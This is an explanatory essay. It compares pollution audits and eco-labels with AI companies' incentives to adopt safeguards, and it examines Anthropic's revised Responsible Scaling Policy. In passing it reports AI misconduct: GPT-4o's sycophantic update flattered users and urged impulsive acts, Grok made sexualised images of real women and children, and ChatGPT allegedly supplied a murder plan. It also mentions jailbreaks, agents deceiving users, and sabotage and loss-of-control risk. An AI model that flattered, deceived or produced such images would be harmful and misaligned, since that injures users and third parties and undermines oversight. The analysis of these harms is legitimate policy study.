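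Six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, though this was significant only at the 10% level, and air pollution did not change significantly. One common measure of water pollution is how much oxygen microbes use up as they break down the waste. Among plants that sent their waste water straight into the environment, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations in this measure would be about 60 milligrams per litre. These plants averaged 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

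Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up but most other plants little reason to change.

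Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, a funder of the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says software has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015. Nobody has shown that the benefits last, and Duflo and colleagues warn that they could shrink if, for example, the people who check the auditors begin to collude with them.

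A voluntary label might gain less from the same reform, because a company that dislikes a strict certifier can give up the label, while Gujarat's factories could not legally refuse an audit. The auditors in Gujarat also measured pollution, whereas those who certified Responsible Care members checked management systems. Still, in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, including certification under ISO 14001, the audited company hired its own auditor.

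### Certified forests

Even an honest certifier can't tell shoppers whether a forest would have met the FSC's standards without the label.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, studied forest certification in Mexico. They used records of deforestation, certification and logging permits for individual areas of managed forest, and data on the land and the people living there. They matched certified forests with similar uncertified ones and compared how deforestation changed in each group after certification. In general, they found no evidence that certification reduced deforestation, although they could not rule out small effects in some types of forest.

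Self-selection, as in the furniture example, may explain this. An owner that has a logging permit and expects to harvest again has a reason to keep the forest standing with or without a label. But deforestation measures only part of what the FSC requires. If certified loggers damage fewer streams and leave more old trees, the forest may improve even if its area stays the same.

The evidence from Indonesia is more encouraging. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (2015), Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak compared villages in certified logging areas on Borneo with similar villages in uncertified ones, and estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification may have had more effect there because Borneo was losing its forests quickly.

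Certification may also help some plants and animals. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias et al., 2024) reviewed 57 studies from around the world. Certified forests had more plant species, and threatened species tended to do better in them, but the overall effect on biodiversity was neutral. The certified forests may already have had more plant species before certification.

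The FSC has existed since 1993, but researchers still have too few good studies to estimate an average effect. In *Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*, Doswald, Murat and Prowse (2025) found 45 evaluations of certification or land rights reforms in developing countries. They could combine the results for land rights but found too few studies of certification to do the same. In *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (2025) also describe the earlier evidence on deforestation as inconclusive for both the FSC and its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification.

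### Shoppers, shops and dolphins

Many shoppers like eco-labels but will not pay much for them. *Determining Consumer Preferences for Ecolabeled Forest Products* (Anderson and Hansen, 2004) describes an experiment at two Home Depot shops in Oregon that sold identical plywood with and without an eco-label. At the same price, the labelled plywood outsold the other by more than two to one, but when it cost 2% more, its share of sales fell to 37%. Even if everyone paid the 2% premium, little would be left for better forestry after shops, manufacturers and certifiers had taken their shares.

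A label can still work without a price premium if large buyers refuse goods that lack it. US law, for example, requires federal agencies to buy products that have the Energy Star label or meet a similar government standard.

Large buyers also gave the dolphin-safe label on canned tuna much of its power. In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins, and fishing crews caught the tuna by surrounding the dolphins with nets. In April 1990, after a consumer boycott, the three companies that dominated the US canned tuna market announced they would stop buying fish caught this way. Congress legally defined "dolphin-safe" later that year. In *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (2002), Teisl, Roe and Hicks found that the label increased canned tuna's market share, so the companies had a commercial reason to keep using it.

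The number of dolphins killed by the fishery fell from about 130,000 in 1986 to about 97,000 in 1989, about 15,000 in 1992 and fewer than 4,000 in 1993. The label probably helped, but it wasn't the only cause. In 1992 the countries that fished there agreed to put observers on every large boat and to limit the number of dolphins each boat could kill. Many crews sold their tuna outside the United States and kept surrounding dolphins thousands of times a year, but they became much better at releasing them alive.

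The dolphin-safe label was largely an input standard, because it banned a fishing method instead of limiting the number of dolphins killed. A crew that surrounded dolphins could not use the label even if it released every one unharmed. The label allowed fishing around floating objects, although this method catches far more sharks, turtles and young tuna.

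## Which AI harms cost the company that causes them?

Shoppers who choose a product for its eco-label pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Many AI safeguards don't need such a label, because they protect the customers who pay for them. Others protect strangers, who have no way to reward the company. The private-share model predicts that companies will neglect these safeguards unless they have another reason to adopt them.

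The table starts with the harms that probably cost the company most in proportion to the damage. Nobody has measured these proportions, so the order is a rough judgement.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Main safeguard | How it reaches the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable output and hijacked agents | Paying customers | Testing, defences against prompt injection | Lost sales |
| Theft of a model | The company, then victims of misuse | Computer security | Loss of its lead over competitors |
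| Dangerous advice, encouragement of suicide | Users and their families | Crisis responses, parental controls | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Flattery and dependence | Users, often without noticing | Training against flattery | Complaints, though usage may rise |
| Fraud, sexual deepfakes, biological and cyber attacks | People who may never use the product | Refusals, filters, account monitoring | Regulators, and lawsuits if victims can trace the harm |
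| Loss of control over an AI system, other catastrophes | Potentially everyone | Tests for dangerous abilities, delayed release | At most, the loss of the whole company |

### Customers and the company's own property

A business that puts an AI model in front of the public is usually the first to pay for the model's mistakes. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed them about bereavement fares. A loss like this reaches the software's supplier only if the business demands a better product or buys elsewhere. Large customers can do both. For example, Salesforce's clients in finance and health care pushed the company towards Anthropic's model for security reasons.

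Customer complaints protect outsiders less well than they protect customers. If an attacker hijacks a bank's AI agent and steals from the bank, the bank will complain to its supplier. But if the attacker uses the agent to send fraudulent messages to strangers, the victims have no contract with the supplier and may never learn which model wrote the messages.

AI companies also have a strong reason to prevent theft of their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief can run the model without paying for its training, and can remove its safeguards. But the company's loss depends on its sales, not on how much harm the thief could do. Suppose a theft would cost the company $20 billion and other people another $20 billion. The company would bear half the harm, so the a(2 − a) rule gives 75% of the attainable gain. If a more capable model let the thief do $180 billion of harm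 to others while the company still lost $20 billion, the company's share would fall to 10% and the gain to 19% of what is attainable.

A company's incentive to keep its model weights secret also depends on its business model. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version. Meta did not make its money selling access to the model, so it had less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to keep the weights secret.

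### Users who come to harm

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself. By the end of September, OpenAI had introduced parental controls, which let parents restrict a teenager's use of ChatGPT and can alert them to signs of acute distress. The timing suggests that the lawsuit and its publicity at least hastened the change, although legislators were also pressing the company. Nobody has shown how much harm the controls have prevented.

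More lawsuits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by parents whose daughter died after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents families and users, announced further suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

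Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider similar claims. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. A company can reduce its exposure to that kind of claim by making its product safer, but also by promising less about its safety.

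Chat records make these harms easier to trace than most, because families can read what the chatbot wrote, but many victims will never sue. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, about as many as ChatGPT had each week in spring 2025 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A fault in it leads to 50 deaths a year, and preventing each one is worth $10 million to society. The harm is $500 million, or $1 per user, so a safeguard that prevented all the deaths for 50 cents per user would be worthwhile. If every family sued and won $10 million, the company would save money by adopting the safeguard. If only one family in five sued and won, the safeguard would still cost 50 cents per user but would save the company only 20 cents per user in damages.

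### Flattery that users like

A safeguard is hardest to justify commercially when the harmful behaviour attracts customers. In the first example, each unit of safety effort saved the company 3. If each unit also cost it 4 in lost usage, the company would lose money by making any effort.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have this effect. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

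Customer feedback had helped cause the problem. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's written rules for its models had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025).

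Public complaints then prompted a response that the rules had not. VentureBeat (2025) describes growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives over a model that supported even delusions and destructive ideas. The episode shows that reputational pressure can work within days when a fault is obvious and embarrassing.

The earlier case is weaker evidence that pressure from users corrects subtler flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI responded to its users both times, but the second time they were asking for a model that had been criticised for pleasing them too much.

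The attorneys general now allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent, according to Bernard and Hendrix. If the states win, lawsuits could offset the commercial gain from flattery. But the harm may be hard to prove, because a user who has become a little too reliant on a chatbot has no obvious injury to show a court.

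### Sexualised images made with Grok

People depicted in deepfakes have even less influence as customers, because they may never have used the tool. Grok, the chatbot of xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has a public account on xAI's social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which used a broader definition and included men and children, estimated 65%. Its random sample of 20,000 images contained 101 sexualised images of children, which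 implies about 23,000 in total.

The company did well at first. On 6 January X's head of product announced that the network had just had the highest engagement in its history. He did not mention the images, and we can't tell how much of the traffic they brought in. The scandal did not stop xAI's fundraising either. The company announced the same day that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than Musk had sought (Hinchliffe 2026, *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*), though investors had probably made their decisions earlier.

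Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States also quickly opened investigations, and US lawmakers asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's public account to paying users, and the following week it barred requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) records that some countries, notably Malaysia, imposed bans, and that some of these were lifted in response to safety measures. A ban harms a company immediately because it loses access to that country's users.

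The restrictions covered the images that outsiders could most easily see, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual content in private. This pattern fits the private-share model.

Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that in February Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of people even when users told it the subjects did not consent. In April NBC News found that Grok was still posting such images publicly, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported a similar finding in June.

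SpaceX raised a record $75 billion when it went public that June, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), even though it had warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of the investigations. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* mentions a similar warning from a group of nonprofits about xAI's safety record. Most investors presumably bought shares for the rockets and satellites, which weakens any penalty for Grok.

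In August SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside $354 million for probable losses in court (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). That is about 0.5% of the money it had raised in June. Only part of the $354 million relates to Grok's images, because the company also faces disputes over privacy and patents (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026).

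The eventual cost could be much higher. Women whose images Grok altered have brought a proposed class action, which a federal judge refused to pause or move to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November, alleging that they misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If Oregon wins on that argument, a company could not avoid liability merely by promising less about its safeguards.

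New laws also increase companies' potential losses. Minnesota's ban on tools that make non-consensual sexual images took effect on 1 August, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation, after xAI failed to block it, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports. Just over 700 maximum fines would exceed the total SpaceX had set aside in August. The European Union's ban on such tools took effect in December.

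Older laws have worked slowly and left gaps. The UK regulator Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, nine months after it began. The Online Safety Act does not let Ofcom investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Scrutiny has still had some effect. When Ofcom told X that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, X immediately fixed the fault, although it was separate from the one that prompted the investigation.

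EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, X's three reports never mentioned Grok, and one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X appears to have complied only symbolically. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

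xAI has tried to put the blame on users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. Such suits may deter some abusers, but they do nothing to make the tool refuse the next request.

### Fraud and attacks that are hard to trace

Grok's victims knew which company's product had made the pictures because Grok's account had posted them. But the victim of a fraudulent email or a computer break-in usually can't tell whether the criminal used AI, or which company's model it was. If only one victim in a hundred can trace the harm to the right company and recover the full loss, the company's private share is 1%, and the a(2 − a) rule gives about 2% of the attainable gain.

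Lawsuits can make a company pay for some harm to third parties. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a personalised plan for murdering him. That claim depends on records of what ChatGPT wrote. Criminals who run a stolen or openly published model on their own computers leave no such records with the company that made it.

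Companies still refuse many dangerous requests, and some monitor accounts for signs of crime. Anthropic restricted its model's answers on biology even though this frustrated customers. Such measures are easier to justify when they affect few legitimate users, but many cybersecurity questions are equally useful to attackers and defenders. A company that blocks these questions loses paying customers, and most of the people it protects will never know that it protected them.

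### Harms larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it is worth, even if victims trace every harm and courts make no mistakes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. If a company has assets of y and might cause harm of h, it compares the cost of taking care with whichever of y and h is smaller. Once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, further increases don't change its calculation.

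A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of harm bears at most 10% of it, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Under the a(2 − a) rule, where a is the share of the harm the company bears, a company with a 10% share achieves 19% of the attainable gain by acting in its own interest. If the possible harm is $100 trillion, the company bears at most 1% of it and achieves about 2% of the gain.

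The true share could be even lower, because owners can put a risky business into a separate company with few assets, and there might be no working courts after the worst catastrophes. The company may even do nothing, as in the earlier laboratory example, if protection requires a large initial investment or a long delay before release.

The same limit can make a reckless release look profitable. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could release a model with an 80% chance of earning it another $2 trillion and a 20% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm to other people. The company can lose only its $1 trillion, so it expects to gain 1.6 − 0.2, or $1.4 trillion. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose 2 − 1.6, or $0.4 trillion.

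Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, could cause harm on this scale. Courts may be able to deal with smaller incidents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October lawsuits also raise concerns about agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa has made a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Lawsuits over small incidents could give companies a reason to fix faults that might later cause a disaster, if the same faults cause both.

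### What insurance can add

Governments could require AI companies to hold more assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful when insurers cannot. For example, a nuclear plant pays a higher premium if INPO's inspectors give it a bad grade. If AI companies all paid the same premium regardless of their safeguards, insurance would shift the cost of accidents to insurers without rewarding companies for preventing them.

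Asset requirements may keep out companies that would have done more good than harm, and no AI company could meet a requirement to hold $10 trillion.

Some insurers would rather not cover harm from generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude such harm from general business liability policies. A business whose policy has this exclusion bears more of its own losses, so it has more reason to demand a reliable model from its supplier. But the people it harms may get less compensation if it cannot pay.

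Insurance is more promising for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from bad advice or stolen data, because insurers can learn from past claims. They have no comparable claims record for an AI-assisted pandemic.

### Why companies might do more

A company might take more care than its own liability suggests because an accident would damage the whole industry. Suppose five AI companies are worth $1 trillion each, and an accident that does $10 trillion of harm would destroy all five. Together they would bear half the harm, and if they acted as one, that would be enough to achieve 75% of the attainable gain. But a company acting alone bears only a tenth of the harm, so the five would need a way to make one another take care, like the one US nuclear companies set up after Three Mile Island.

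The Grok scandal gives this argument only modest support. Minnesota and the European Union responded with bans that also cover other companies' tools, so xAI's rivals bore some of the consequences. But a ban like this has little effect on a rival whose product already refuses to undress people in images. After a disaster, politicians might restrict every advanced model, which would give rivals much more reason to care, but the harm would already have happened.

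Founders and staff may also care about more than profit. Anthropic risked revenue by refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI whistleblowers have said the company fails to address dangers it should know about, and the attorneys general rely on their statements. Employees who speak out make it harder for a company to pretend to be safe, even when its managers would prefer that they stay quiet.

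Good intentions can fade, however. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also fault OpenAI in their complaints for not fulfilling its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research and for largely abandoning its non-profit status. Companies also choose whom to hire, and the small size of Grok's safety team suggests that xAI gave the work little priority. One careless company can do great harm even if its competitors employ many conscientious people.

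Some safety research pays for itself by improving the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of research on making AI systems follow human intentions. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The technique became central to ChatGPT, and because customers liked it, OpenAI did not need a legal requirement to use it.

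The same technique can also reward flattery, as the April 2025 update showed. Not every safeguard makes a model more useful to the person paying for it. Training a model to follow instructions better helps customers but can also help criminals.

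## Do AI companies' safety frameworks hold when they become costly?

A frontier safety framework is a company's promise to adopt safeguards that its customers may never ask for. Keeping the promise costs little while the company's models are too weak to do much damage, but it becomes expensive later, when the company may have to hold back a product while its rivals sell theirs.

### How a framework works

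*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks. A framework typically starts with capability thresholds, abilities that would make a model too dangerous for the company's existing safeguards. The company tests its models for these abilities and adds stronger safeguards if a model has them. Someone must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

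The table shows how this works for one threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Part | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons |
| Test | Anthropic and outside parties evaluate the model, and Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months |
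| Safeguards | Filters on dangerous questions and answers, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, security against theft |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors |

The chief executive judges the safeguards on products that the company wants to sell. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose.

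### What the early versions achieved

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever their abilities outran its safeguards, according to the text reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

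In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level of its safety framework for some of its models, because it could no longer make a good case that they were unlikely to help novices build chemical or biological weapons. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he believes that without such a policy Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Engineers had to add classifiers to Claude's production systems to block these prompts, and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked,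 decide whom to exempt, and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms used the same classifiers. Any of these teams could have put the work off, but a public goal with the leadership's backing made that harder.

If Karnofsky is right, the framework had an additional effect. He has an interest in the policy's success, but he admits he is unsure whether the filters were worth so much effort.

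The effect on security is less clear. Staff disagreed about whether the third level required Anthropic to stop its own skilled employees from stealing a model's weights. In version 2.2, which took effect the same month Anthropic activated the third level, the company excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It reasoned that novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from a stolen model. Karnofsky credits the policy with expanding Anthropic's security work, but he thinks the company probably met the lower standard even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

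### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to pause if it could not meet stricter standards in future.

Anthropic (2026) described the policy's record as mixed. It said it had introduced the third-level safeguards "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and governments in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them. Anthropic's example may not be the only reason other companies adopted frameworks, since governments were also asking AI companies for safety commitments at the time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates its first framework to May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's.

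The thresholds were harder to measure than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

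Anthropic also concluded that it could not achieve the later safeguards alone. The old policy implied that more capable models would need protection from state-backed hackers. RAND, a research organisation, has judged that reaching its highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect them well enough by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

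Karnofsky adds that the pause commitment gave Anthropic's staff a strong reason to conclude from their tests that a model fell short of the higher thresholds. If the company declared that a model had crossed one, it would have to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the company and, in his view, do little for the public. He does not think staff made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure.

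One of these decisions came shortly before the rewrite, on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, but two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one.

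Anthropic has since revised the higher threshold twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a measure of AI capability normally grows 9-fold in a year. At twice that rate it would grow 81-fold, because two years' progress would happen in one.

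In version 3.4 Anthropic added that the doubling in the rate of progress must be an actual acceleration. For example, if progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI and AI keeps it at a factor of 9, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but that alone does not put the model over the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. Under the revision, AI could also be doing a large share of the research before the strictest safeguards apply.

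Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a total risk of about 5%. If one of them pauses, the total falls to about 4%, unless the pause makes the other four more dangerous. For this argument to hold, the pause would have to raise the other four companies' combined risk by more than one percentage point. If the company that paused were unusually careful, with a risk of only 0.2%, an increase of 0.2 points elsewhere would cancel the benefit. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of how much risk a pause would remove or how much it would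 add elsewhere. Its argument could be right, but it also favours the choice that is better for Anthropic's business.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics accept that the old policy was unworkable but still accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replies that he was only saying what the conditions were, not that Anthropic would never change them.

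*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that the commitment always had exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened this exception in the second version, in October 2024. If a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, the company "might lower its Required Safeguards", but it would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

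A careful reader could therefore have known from late 2024 that the pause was conditional. But the exception applied when a competitor was already creating a serious risk, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic could cross a threshold first. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its commitment was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

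Mowshowitz and Habryka complain that Anthropic benefited from appearing to have made a firmer promise than it had, because people relied on that promise when deciding whether to support the company or work there. Neither thinks that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would.

Safety promises are easy to break because the rewards often come years before the cost. Suppose a promise earns a company 2 a year in trust and recruits, and keeping it will eventually cost 20. If that cost comes due after three years, the company has already gained 6, and it does better to break the promise unless doing so would lose it more than 20 in trust. The public can make the promise more credible by raising that penalty, but outsiders who think the promise was unwise may not want to punish the company that much.

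### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, and grades its own progress toward them. The goals are not binding, but Karnofsky expects them to work better than the old requirements because they are achievable. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because its goals were public and had the leadership's support, so staff who neglected them would embarrass the company.

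By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals, both of them input goals. It had launched several ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for those projects.

The new risk reports cover Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report has to assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic considers it justified. Williams and Freund see this as a real improvement, because no other leading AI company explains such decisions in a structured way. They were initially negative about version 3.0, largely because it dropped the pause, but became more positive as they studied it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

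Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. When Anthropic published version 3.0, none of its models required an outside review, but the company was already running trials of the process.

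The rules for choosing reviewers address some of the problems with paid auditors. Reviewers must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic selects them, subject to the trust's approval, whereas in the Gujarat experiment the researchers assigned auditors at random. The reviewers also have no power to stop a release.

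Anthropic's staff are another check, because they can object if the public version of a report hides too much. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the full report. Anthropic now has to share it with at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal cuts. The company says it needs to protect very sensitive information as it grows.

Each year an outside party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but it does not assess "substantive outcomes". Responsible Care's auditors had a similar task, and researchers found that their audits had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents.

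### What happens if a rival is careless?

A table in an appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors' conduct. Its first two rows cover models that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
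| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

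Anthropic promises least in the last situation, which is the most worrying for the public. The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four competitors, and each independently has a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is 66%. If each has a 70% chance, it is only 24%. Some careful companies will also be unable to prove it.

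OpenAI is more direct in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI can do so only if the overall level of risk does not increase.

That condition could be strict or loose, depending on how OpenAI measures risk. Suppose five companies each release an unguarded model, and each model has an independent 20% chance of giving an attacker the help they need. The first model creates a risk of 20%. The second adds 16 percentage points and the fifth adds only 8, but all five together raise the risk to 67%. Each company after the first can truthfully say that it added less risk than the one before. The condition would rule out even the fifth release if OpenAI applied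 it literally, but not if OpenAI ignored small increases.

Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges that its security measures will deliver their full benefit only if much of the industry adopts them, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This gives the company a reason to wait for others. Even so, the April 2026 version of its framework requires it to assess some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard against misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

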